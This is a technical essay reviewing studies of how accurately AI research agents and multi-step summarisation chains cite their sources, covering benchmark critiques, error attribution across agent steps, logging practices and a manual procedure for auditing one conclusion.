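Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48% compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The three open models failed to produce a cited report in 60% to 83% of attempts. When they did produce one, the cited pages supported the facts between 24% and 51% of the time.

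The sample may be only 30 attempts per model rather than 130. One model produced a cited report on 83.3% of questions and another on 96.7%. Neither figure is possible with 130 attempts, but all the published shares fit 30. That still gives plenty of citations for most of the frontier models (the team checked 2,159 links for GPT-5.4 alone), but the score for the open model Pixtral Large may come from only five reports.

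The scores for support may also be too low. When uncited sentences come before a cited one, the code assigns the citation to all of them. This rule is reasonable because models often put a single reference at the end of a passage, but it also counts missing citations as unsupported ones. If the hospital's report reads "Staff were tired. On one ward the infusion pump alarm had been switched off", with a citation of report 23 at the end, the judge will search report 23 for evidence that staff were tired. The judge also sees only one page at a time, so two pages that support a sentence only in combination will both fail. A fact also fails if the judge is uncertain.

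Truncating the source text could have an even larger effect. For the relevance verdict, the judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page (roughly 800 words). The paper gives no limit for the factual verdict, but if the same one applied, a good citation would fail whenever the supporting passage came later in the page. Suppose 90% of citations are sound, but 30% of those rely on a passage beyond the cutoff. The judge would then find support for only 63% of all citations. The relevance score would hardly change, because the opening of a page usually makes its subject clear. Truncation and careless citing would therefore both produce high relevance with low support, and the published scores can't be used to tell which occurred.

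The team checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and doesn't report how often they agreed with it. The judge's accuracy matters most for the models with the lowest failure rates. If the judge made errors at the rates Leung and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, correcting for them would reduce Opus 4.5's failure rate from 23% to about 8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 52% to about 50%. Those error rates come from different material, so the corrected figures are only an illustration.

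### What happened when models searched more

The PwC team also tested whether more research leads to better citations. They limited how many tool calls, such as web searches, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make, and scored the reports the same way. The table gives the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
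| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The team attributes the decline in support to information overload. On this view, a model that has read more pages has more chances to mix up their facts or credit a fact to the wrong page. (The paper's headline of a 42% average drop is in percentage points, the mean of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6.)

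Opus's curve fell fairly steadily up to 50 calls and then levelled off. GPT-5.4's fell 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. The paper doesn't report how many citations each figure is based on, and a model with two tool calls may not cite much. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 citations out of 14, which would give a 95% interval from about 52% to 92%. Opus's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5.

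The main test's results also give some reason to doubt the GPT-5.4 curve. GPT-5.4 scored 48% in that test, where the frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but in the depth experiment it scored 37% or less at every limit from 70 calls up. Something other than search depth, perhaps the choice of questions, must have changed the score by ten points or more.

Truncating the text shown to the judge could also explain some of the decline. A model that makes 150 tool calls can cite details deep inside long documents, which the judge would miss, while a model that makes two can cite only what it finds on a few pages, probably simple facts near the top. The experiment is decent evidence that support gets worse as models search more, since both models declined, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A builder could settle the question for their own system by giving the judge the full text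 and repeating the test at three or four search depths.

### Pages that never existed

Rao and colleagues tested only whether cited web pages exist. Their program requested each address and, if the page failed to load, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They call a dead page stale if the archive has a copy, and hallucinated if it doesn't.

The main comparison covers ten models and agents answering the questions in DeepResearch Bench. The abstract mentions 53,090 addresses, but the table for these ten totals 23,269. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research did worst, with 18.5% of its addresses dead and 13.3% hallucinated. OpenAI Deep Research had 10.1% dead but only 3.5% hallucinated, so most of its dead pages had once existed. For four OpenAI models with ordinary web search, the archive had no copy of any dead page, which suggests that the models made up those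 addresses instead of copying them from search results.

The paper concludes that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But the study includes only two such agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, was below the average for ordinary search. The gap between the two agents is much larger than the gap between deep research agents and models with ordinary search.

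Three somewhat newer models answered questions in 32 academic and professional fields, citing 168,021 web addresses. The share of dead pages was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates depended heavily on subject, with Claude's at 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. They also depended heavily on which pages were counted as dead. Reddit blocks automated checks, and 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations went there. The team counted those pages as live after checking some by hand. Counting them as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's rate to 26.7%.

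The team describes its rates for hallucinated addresses as lower bounds, but part of the reasoning seems backwards. If a real page goes offline and the archive never saved it, the method wrongly classifies its address as hallucinated, which makes the rate too high. But an invented address counts as live if the website redirects it to a real page, which makes the rate too low, so the reported rate could be above or below the true one.

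Dead links are also the easiest citation failure to fix. The team gave the three newer models a tool that checks web addresses and told them to correct their answers. On 435 questions, the share of cited pages confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocked access. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

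### Why other benchmarks give different figures

In DeepResearch Bench, the four deep research agents had citation accuracy between 78% (OpenAI) and 90% (Perplexity), while the twelve models with ordinary web search scored between 39% and 94%. Rao and colleagues summarise these results as 78% to 94%, which leaves out three Perplexity search models that scored below 78%.

Even so, the agents' scores are far higher than most in *Cited but Not Verified*, perhaps partly because the two studies tested different systems. Du and colleagues tested commercial research products from early 2025, while the PwC team built an agent around newer general models and required a minimum amount of searching. The two sets of questions also overlap only partly.

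The scoring also differs. In DeepResearch Bench, a model extracts statements together with the pages they cite, so uncited sentences aren't scored. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, only one counts. A judge then decides whether the page provides enough evidence for each statement. The PwC method checks whole sentences, including earlier sentences that its rule attaches to a citation. A sentence with four facts fails if the page lacks one of them, although the other three might pass separately in DeepResearch Bench. All these differences would tend to lower the PwC score relative to the DeepResearch Bench score, but neither paper applies the other's method to its own reports, so it's unclear how much of the gap reflects a real difference in citation accuracy.

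The main text of DeepResearch Bench compares only its report-quality scores with human experts. A different judge produces its citation verdicts, so the comparison doesn't establish whether those verdicts are reliable.

An accuracy of around 80% still leaves many errors in a long report. Gemini's agent averaged 111 supported statements per report at 81% accuracy, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the best accuracy, at 94%, but averaged only about ten supported statements per report, which implies fewer than one unsupported statement. Comparing two systems therefore requires both their accuracy and their number of supported statements.

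*DRACO* instead scores citations against criteria written by experts. Perplexity built the benchmark from 100 difficult requests to its own research product. The experts wrote an average of 39 criteria per task, about 5 of which concern citations. The citation criteria mostly award points for citing primary sources and deduct points for specified faults. Rao and colleagues report that the best system earned 65% for citation quality.

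That score measures whether a report cites the documents the experts expected, so it doesn't mean that 35% of its citations were wrong. A report would lose points for citing an accurate newspaper article instead of the company filing the experts wanted, even if the article supports every word. It could also score well despite bad citations elsewhere, as long as it cites all the expected documents. Perplexity's own product came first overall, which is a reason to look for independent results before relying on the ranking.

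### Claims without citations

A system can get a good citation score by citing very little, unless missing citations count against it. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents and found low scores for what it calls citation integrity. Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.03 out of 100 and Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.78, mainly because they rarely attached sources to their claims. Yet the Smolagents system scored highest of the three for factuality and for covering key information, so its reports could be informative while giving a reader almost nothing to trace.

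The best-known early figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who found in 2023 that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that generative search engines wrote, according to Rao and colleagues. This is citation recall, so the other 48.5% includes sentences with no citation, a bad one, or one that gave only partial support. Because it includes missing citations, the 48.5% isn't comparable with the 10–22% failure rate of the agents in DeepResearch Bench, and the difference doesn't show how much citation has improved since 2023.

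### Models released since September 2026

No published study appears to report how often cited texts support the claims made by a model released since September 2026, though two papers from November 2026 come close.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) compared nine research systems on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. GPT-6 in ChatGPT Deep Research got the highest score for evidence, 86 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Research got 70, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in Gemini Deep Research got 46. The score combines ratings of source quality and support with comparisons between reports. The evaluator verifies only claims that could affect its judgement, so 86 doesn't mean that 14% of citations fail. The evidence score is also the evaluator's least reliable. On 80 pairs of reports, the evaluator agreed with people only 59% of the time about which report had better evidence or whether they tied.

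*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports a test in which six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, were asked whether earlier work had already addressed a research question. When the systems were given a set of papers and described one as a near match for the question, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims, or 68%. The published interval is very wide, from 38% to 100%. The result covers only claims that a paper is a close match, which are tempting to overstate, so it is weak evidence about ordinary factual citations. The more useful finding for a builder is that the systems rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones when they checked their own work.

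### How often people misreport their sources

People make these mistakes too. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that checked claims in medical publications against the sources they cited. They estimate that 16.9% of the claims didn't match the source. About half of these were major errors, usually claims that the source didn't support at all. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s.

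The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per reference or per quotation. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, about 1.56 times on average in the studies that counted. With 100 references and 156 quotations, 25 errors would be 25% of references but 16% of quotations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a total error rate of 25.4%. When Jergas and Baethge reanalysed its 28 studies in 2025, estimating the number of quotations where a study had counted only references, the rate fell to 17.0%. In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, a review of studies published up to July 2017, the rate is 24.1 errors per 100 references or 14.5 per 100 quotations.

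The 16.9% figure is only a rough guide. The 22 studies with estimated quotation counts gave 12.7%, and the other 24 gave 21.5%. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. None of the 46 studies counted claims that should have had a citation but didn't.

The agents in DeepResearch Bench did about as well as the medical authors, with failure rates of 10% to 22%. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the best frontier model did somewhat worse, at 23%, and most did far worse, at 40% or more. Neither comparison is fair. People who typically knew the subject checked the medical citations, whereas a model checked the systems' citations, possibly from truncated text. Many of the medical studies also counted citing a review article for somebody else's finding as an error, but an automatic judge would accept such a citation if the review supported the claim.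 A fair test would mix human and machine citations and have the same people check both without knowing which was which.

### Which figures apply to chains of summaries

The researchers could not count the merges in any of the systems that produced these rates. The search engines that Liu and colleagues tested, and most models with ordinary web search, probably write fairly directly from the pages they find. Their failure rates are most relevant to the lowest level of a chain, where the model cites source documents while writing a first-level summary.

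Tests of deep research agents come closer to measuring a whole chain, because many agents condense their notes along the way and researchers compare the final sentences with the original pages. Du and colleagues point out that the internal workings of such agents aren't transparent, so researchers can't tell from the scores how much each merge contributed to the errors. It would be wrong to compound a 20% failure rate for an agent's final report over three merges, since that rate already includes any errors from the agent's own condensing.

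The rates of citations to non-existent pages shouldn't apply to a well-built chain, because its code rejects any citation that isn't in its table of sources. Citations can still be off-topic or unsupported.

The search-depth experiment didn't involve merges, so it is only indirect evidence about chains. If overload did cause the decline, merges with a small fan-in might produce more accurate citations, because the model has fewer texts to keep apart. But a smaller fan-in also means more levels, and so more chances for wording to drift. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

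Human authors sometimes make secondary quotations, citing a text that itself cites the real source, such as a review article that reports the result of a trial. Baethge and Jergas found that secondary quotations made up 5.3% of quotations in the 18 studies that counted them, and note that secondary quotations have high error rates. A final report that presents an intermediate summary as its evidence makes a secondary quotation in every sentence.

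Missing citations are a particular risk in chains of summaries, because merging summaries can drop a citation that existed one level down. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), one agent's research notes cited Berkshire's 1992 letter to shareholders. The coordinating agent paraphrased the notes and dropped the citation. Someone scoring only the finished text would record an uncited claim, although its source was still in the notes.

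## Finding the step at which an error entered

Suppose an end-to-end check rejects conclusion A because report 23 doesn't support it. The mistake could have entered at any of the three merges between report 23 and the final report, and a builder who rewrites the wrong prompt will see the same mistake again. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch and colleagues describe a way to find the responsible step, which they tested on three open-source deep research systems.

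The systems are Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 they held the top three places among open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard. Each divides the work among agents, which are models with their own instructions and tools. The main agents play much the same roles as the levels of the hospital's tree:

- A searcher condenses web pages into short summaries or copies out snippets, like the merges that write first-level summaries.
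- A researcher combines the searcher's output into notes with citations, like the merges that write second-level summaries.
- An orchestrator turns the notes into the final report.

MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report before the orchestrator edits it, and AI-Q has a planner, which writes the outline. Unlike the hospital's system, these agents decide what to look for and may revise a draft several times. Even so, a fact from a web page is typically rewritten two or three times before it reaches the reader.

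### Testing one step against its inputs

At the core of the method is a local check that covers citations as well as content. It takes the inputs as given, so a step that faithfully repeats a false note passes. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, makes the judgements. For each sentence, the check runs as follows:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. Code confirms that the passages really appear there, and the judge decides whether together they support the whole sentence. If they don't, the verdict is "hallucination".
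2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage, since a citation may come at the end of a paragraph.
3. Code removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the verdict is "reliance on uncited input".
4. The judge works out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the verdict is "uncited output".
5. Code keeps only the passages whose citations all appear among the sentence's own. If these no longer support the sentence, the verdict is "insufficient citations". Otherwise the sentence passes.

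The table shows how the final merge could earn each verdict when it writes conclusion A.

| Verdict | Second-level summary 2 | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "A nurse silenced the alarm for two minutes", citing report 23 | "The alarm had been switched off", citing report 23 |
| Reliance on uncited input | "The alarm had been switched off", with no citation | The same words, citing report 23 |
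| Uncited output | "The alarm had been switched off", citing report 23 | The same words, with no citation |
| Insufficient citations | "The alarm had been switched off", citing report 23 | The same words, citing report 32 |

"Hallucination" here means only that the step's own inputs don't support the sentence. For example, when AI-Q's orchestrator summarised a Japanese study of what people would pay for safer food, two parts of its sentence weren't in any of its inputs. Some of those points were in the cited study, though, which the model may have remembered from training.

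The last test in effect treats all of a passage's citations as needed together, even when one would be enough. Suppose summary 2 cites reports 23 and 29, either of which would be enough alone, and conclusion A cites only report 23. The check discards the passage from summary 2 and returns "insufficient citations", although A's citation is sound. This probably makes some of the mistake rates below too high.

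To test the method, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two annotators labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The method gave the same label as the annotators for 76% of the sentences (a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the first two annotators). It picked the same supporting passages in 75% of the relevant cases. With only 50 sentences, the 95% interval for the 76% runs from about 63% to 86%.

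All 50 sentences came from final reports, so nobody checked the method's verdicts on the lower levels. Tracing an error through those levels requires several correct verdicts in a row. If each were right 76% of the time, independently of the others, three in a row would be right 44% of the time. The 44% estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because confusing two citation verdicts counts as a mismatch but still identifies the right step.

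### Following conclusion A downwards

Tracing starts with a sentence in the final report that has failed an end-to-end check. The method runs the local check on the step that wrote the sentence. If the sentence fails, the method attributes the error to that step and stops. If it passes, the method checks the steps that wrote its supporting passages, and continues back this way until it finds a failure or reaches a source document.

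Suppose report 23 reads "I silenced the pump alarm for two minutes while I changed the bag", but first-level summary 6 says that the alarm "had been switched off". Both later merges repeat this, and all three versions cite report 23. The trace then runs like this:

1. The end-to-end check compares conclusion A with report 23 and rejects it.
2. The local check on the final merge finds the same statement in second-level summary 2, with the same citation. The final merge passes.
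3. The local check on summary 2 finds the statement in first-level summary 6, again with the same citation. Summary 2 passes.
4. The local check on summary 6 searches reports 21 to 24 and finds nothing to support "switched off". The verdict is hallucination, and the method blames the merge that wrote summary 6.

AI-Q produced a similar chain. A search summary claimed that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and others, which none of the retrieved pages said. The researcher repeated part of the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator repeated both. In another case, a researcher invented a set of commands for scheduling Google's cloud servers. The orchestrator reduced them to a vague remark about scheduled limits, which is harder to recognise as false, and kept the citation to Google's documentation. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which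 tested six agents on 100 tasks chosen for provoking hallucinations, also identifies the spread of errors from one step to the next as a cause of failure.

If the wording instead drifts a little at each merge, every local check may pass, and the trace reaches report 23 without blaming anyone.

### Where the three systems failed

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench and tested up to 10 sentences per agent and question, or 110 to 200 per role. They also traced the failures in the final reports. In an end-to-end check, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

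| System | Agent and output | Model | Sentences or snippets with mistakes | Share of final errors blamed on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets | Search service | 3.8% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
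| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
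| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |

The reliable steps all work on a single document. Even GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in MS-Agent, made mistakes in only 0.9% of its one-page summaries. AI-Q's search summaries combine up to three pages and contain mistakes 62% of the time, although the search service's own model may explain some of that gap. A builder could probably use a cheap model for the lowest level, as long as each call covers one document, and spend the savings on the merges.

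About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In contrast, 95% of TrajectoryKit's final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Yet TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a measure of overall quality, so a good quality score doesn't show that the citations support the claims.

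MS-Agent's problem is partly clerical. Its agents cite internal notes by a short code, and each note lists the web addresses behind it. The orchestrator should replace each code with those addresses, but it sometimes leaves the code in the final report, where it means nothing to a reader. Hirsch and colleagues therefore ignored such citations when scoring. The equivalent in a chain with one-level pointers would be a final report that cites "summary 6, sentence 2" and leaves the reader to trace it to report 23. A program can follow those pointers without error, so builders should use one instead of a model.

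### Whether the top level deserves the blame

The method attributes 84.7% of errors to AI-Q's orchestrator, even though the orchestrator makes mistakes less than half as often as the researcher. This may be because every sentence in the report goes through the orchestrator, while much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. But the method also biases the result toward the orchestrator, because it starts at the top and stops at the first failure.

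Suppose summary 6 changes "silenced" to "switched off", and the final merge drops the citation to report 23. The trace ends immediately with the result "uncited output". If a builder restores the citation, the sentence will cite report 23 but still wrongly say "switched off".

The published figures give a rough estimate of how many errors this rule misses in AI-Q. The rule attributes 200 errors to the orchestrator, 35 to the researcher and about 1 to the searcher. About 140 of the orchestrator's errors concerned only citations, so the notes supported those sentences, and any mistakes in the notes went unexamined. About 56% of the researcher's sampled sentences were hallucinations. If the notes behind those 140 errors were typical, about 78 of them would contain a hallucination.

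That is probably too high, since most of AI-Q's final sentences passed the end-to-end check, which would be unlikely with such poor notes. A lower estimate uses only the sentences where the orchestrator made no mistake. If the 236 errors cover every sentence that failed, about 335 others passed. Lower steps then introduced errors into 36 of the 371 sentences the orchestrator handled correctly, or about 10%. Applying that rate to the 140 citation errors gives 14. The rule may therefore hide between about 14 and nearly 80 errors.

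False alarms by the judge also shift blame upwards. In a different test, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly failed 18% of good sentences. At that rate, the judge would blame one of the later merges 33% of the time, because it has two chances to stop too early before it reaches summary 6.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares the original conclusion with each lower level in turn, and stops only after a set number of levels in a row fail to support it. If the conclusion is found to be unsupported, the method attributes the error to the lowest level whose text still supported it. In the hospital example, summaries 2 and 6 both support conclusion A and report 23 doesn't, so the method attributes the error to summary 6. Because the method ignores citations, a dropped citation in the final report wouldn't change the result.

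For merged summaries of 22 books, Metropolitansky and Larson found that 32% of the unsupported claims entered at the final summary, 47% one level down and 20% at the lowest level. On news articles summarised by GraphRAG, only 22% entered at the final answer. The contrast with AI-Q remains when citation errors are excluded, since about 60 of AI-Q's 73 hallucinations (82%) were attributed to its orchestrator.

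The contrast may come partly from real differences between the systems and partly from the rules for assigning blame. The book figures rest on an average of only 24 claims for each version of the method. Human annotators labeled whether claims were supported but not where errors entered, so the data can't show which rule is more accurate.

People who debug teams of agents use other definitions of blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the result. If there is one planted error, that step is the merge that produced summary 6. If there are two, no step meets this definition, because correcting either the wording "switched off" or the missing citation leaves the other error in place.

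Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If the hospital had a step for checking conclusion A against report 23, and that step missed the mistake, they would attribute the failure to that step. This rule is sensible for deciding which component to improve, but it doesn't show where the false statement came from.

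The simplest solution is to keep checking a chain of summaries after a failure and record every mistake. If the failure is a citation error, the passages the judge found still lead to the next level. After a hallucination, there may be no supporting passage to follow, so code has to use the stored pointers instead. Conclusion A's whole chain needs only three local checks. After repairing the lowest mistake, the builder can see which of the others remain.

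### Stronger models at higher levels

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the strongest model works at the top level, so it's hard to tell whether a step's errors come from its level or its model. Hallucinations made up 31% of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator and 79% of those by its researcher, which runs on a much smaller model. In MS-Agent, they made up none of the orchestrator's mistakes and 92% of the researcher's. Hirsch and colleagues think the difference in models is the likely reason, and note that TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, hallucinates at every level. They acknowledge that they ran no controlled test.

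TrajectoryKit's results also suggest that mistakes are more common at higher levels. With the same model at each step, the share of sentences with mistakes rose from 14.9% for one-page summaries to 50.0% for researchers and 92.5% for the orchestrator. At least for a small model, combining many notes seems to be much harder than condensing a page.

The way the team assigned citations complicates the comparison further. MS-Agent's notes list their sources only once for the whole note, so the team credited every sentence with the full list. TrajectoryKit's researchers got similar treatment. This generous rule hides most citation mistakes at those steps, which makes hallucinations look like a larger share of the total. AI-Q's researcher cites sources within its text, so its 79% doesn't have this problem. (The judge was also GPT-5 mini, the model that wrote MS-Agent's notes and drafts, and it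 may have missed some of its own mistakes.)

A builder can separate the two effects by running the same tasks four times, once for each combination of a strong or weak model at the top and a strong or weak model below. Without this test, these results are not enough to conclude that the final merge needs the most attention.

### Two small fixes

Based on their diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues made two separate changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes with raw snippets from the pages the notes cited, because snippets were the most reliable text in the system. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information. They tested both on 50 questions. The numbers after ± are standard errors, which measure how much a result could vary by chance.

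| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Chance could easily explain the increase in recall, which the team calls substantial. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between the original and the snippet version is √(3.9² + 4.1²), or 5.7 points. The gain is only 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +16. For the added instruction, the interval is about −5 to +15. The evidence is strongest for the effect of snippets on precision, a gain of 6.5 points with an interval from about −1 to +14.

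These intervals may be too wide, because all three versions answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one version is probably hard for the others, and comparing the versions question by question would remove some of that variation. But the recall gains would be clearly distinguishable from chance only if the scores of the two versions being compared had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.8. The original system also scored 58.7% on the main test's 20 questions and 64.5% on these 50, a larger difference than either fix produced.

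The pattern of errors did change as expected after the team added the instruction. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors must have made up a larger share. The share of errors attributed to the researcher rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. That could mean only that the orchestrator made fewer errors, but we would also expect it if the orchestrator's errors had previously kept the researcher's from being noticed.

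Both changes are easy enough to try anyway. The instruction is only one sentence, and neither change noticeably affected report quality. The snippet result is also more encouraging than Ou and Lapata's experiments, where replacing summaries with source text badly hurt coverage, although AI-Q uses a much stronger model at the top.

### What to log

This kind of diagnosis is possible afterwards only if the system has kept the right records. Chen and colleagues tested a model on 220 failed runs of three agent systems. It identified the responsible step 30% of the time with full logs, 19% without the inputs to each step, and 17% without the inputs or the system's configuration. From a log of outputs alone, a reader can't tell whether a step invented a fact or received it from somewhere else.

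The model's accuracy also depends on how it searches the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposes three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, and repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake. When Chen and colleagues compared them on full logs, the first method found the right step 28% of the time, the second 17%, and the third 13%. With repeated halving, one wrong choice early on rules out the right answer.

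Errors are hard to find even in a good log if it has no pointers. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 logs from research agents and asked them to mark the faulty parts. Models that only read the log found the first error 10% to 16% of the time. The best method found it 24% of the time. It first lists the agent's claims and records where each one appeared, what supported it and which later steps relied on it. A chain with one-level pointers already stores most of that list. The team also found errors in 37% of the runs that reached the right answer, so it's worth tracing some conclusions that look fine.

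For each merge, a builder should keep:

- The full prompt, exactly as the model received it, including the instructions, any earlier summaries and the effects of any truncation.
- The origin of every input. AI-Q's researchers hand over text both in direct replies and in files, so Hirsch and colleagues had to track which agent last wrote each file.
- The raw output, before code changes any citations, and every later edit with the step that made it. Without the edits, the team couldn't have separated the mistakes of MS-Agent's reporter from those of its orchestrator.
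- The table that links the short codes in the prompt to permanent identifiers, and the one-level pointers.
- The name, version and settings of the model, and the version of the code that assembled the prompt.
- The verdict of each check, with the judge's name and the passages it relied on.

Frozen copies of the source documents matter here too. Hirsch and colleagues couldn't test the search snippets in TrajectoryKit because they didn't have the original pages. Intermediate summaries are also easy to lose. Metropolitansky and Larson had to generate new summaries of all 22 books because the existing dataset didn't include every intermediate one.

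Text takes little storage. With reports of 500 words and summaries of 200, the inputs and outputs of the hospital's 21 merges total about 40,000 words, or a quarter of a megabyte.

A builder can use the same log to test a diagnosis by correcting the suspect sentence in summary 6, rerunning the two merges above it and checking whether conclusion A changes. Because a model's output varies between runs, the test needs several runs with the correction and several without. When Chen and colleagues let a model rerun suspect steps, its accuracy rose only from 30% to 33%. However, a tree with fixed merges is much easier to rerun than a team of agents that choose their own next actions.

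## Auditing one conclusion by hand along one path

Suppose a hospital manager is about to spend money on new pump alarms because of conclusion A, and has ten minutes to find out whether it holds. She can judge the 3 links on the path from the final report to report 23, instead of all 84 in the tree, and then compare report 23 directly with the conclusion. She doesn't need to read the logs.

### The procedure

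1. Choose a conclusion that would change a decision if it were wrong.
2. Write down precisely what it claims (who, where, how many, how certain) and what finding would count against it. Do this before opening anything else.
3. Open the sentence one level down that the conclusion points to.
4. Judge whether that sentence, read by itself, supports the one above it. Look for added certainty, lost qualifications and changed numbers.
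5. If the lower sentence has several pointers, follow the one behind the most doubtful part of the claim. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until a pointer leads to a source document, and judge that last link too.
6. Find the exact span in the frozen copy of the document.
7. Read around the span, or read the whole document if it is only a page. Check whether the author saw the event or is passing on somebody else's account.
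8. Put the summaries aside and compare the source with the claim from step 2.

Step 8 is necessary because wording can change slightly at every level even when each link passes its check. Someone with only a minute can use inherited pointers to skip to step 6, and go back to the links only if the comparison fails.

The manager writes down conclusion A as "On one ward, a patient was on an infusion pump whose alarm somebody had switched off". Then she follows the path:

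| Text | Wording | Does the text below support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | "On one ward the infusion pump alarm had been switched off" | Yes |
| Second-level summary 2 | "On Ward 5 the infusion pump alarm had been switched off" | Yes |
| First-level summary 6 | "A nurse on Ward 5 found the infusion pump alarm switched off" | Yes |
| Report 23, the span | "I found the pump alarm switched off" | |
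| Report 23, the next sentence | "It was the spare pump, and no patient was on it" | |

All three links hold, but she has to look beyond the span to judge the third, because the ward's name appears only in the heading of report 23. Conclusion A is literally true, but it fails against the version she wrote down. Anyone who reads it in a report on incidents will assume that the pump was in use, and the sentence after the span contradicts that. Without step 2, she might have matched the words "switched off" and stopped there.

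She has read about 1,100 of the 36,200 words in the collection and its summaries. Readers in the tests of CAMS needed 9 to 31 seconds per claim, so the three judgements would take her at most about a minute and a half, plus the time to read the text around the span.

### What a sound path is worth

If each link holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a three-link path holds with probability 0.95³, or 0.86, and an eight-link path, as in a tree over 65,536 reports, with probability 0.66. These figures are rough because real links aren't independent, since a merge that copies a sentence word for word is unlikely to spoil it.

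On those assumptions, conclusion A has a 14% chance of resting on a bad link before anyone checks it. Suppose the manager notices 80% of bad paths and never rejects a good one. If she finds nothing wrong, the chance of a bad link falls to (0.14 × 0.2) / (0.86 + 0.14 × 0.2), or about 3%. She learns almost nothing about the rest of the report from auditing A.

To learn about the rest, she could pick incident reports at random and follow the path from each one to the top. Her chance of encountering a single bad link depends on the link's level. The last column assumes that she picks ten different reports.

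| Level of the bad link | Paths that cross it | Chance with one random path | Chance with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 16 of 64 | 1/4 | 96% |
| Middle | 4 of 64 | 1/16 | 50% |
| Bottom | 1 of 64 | 1/64 | 16% |

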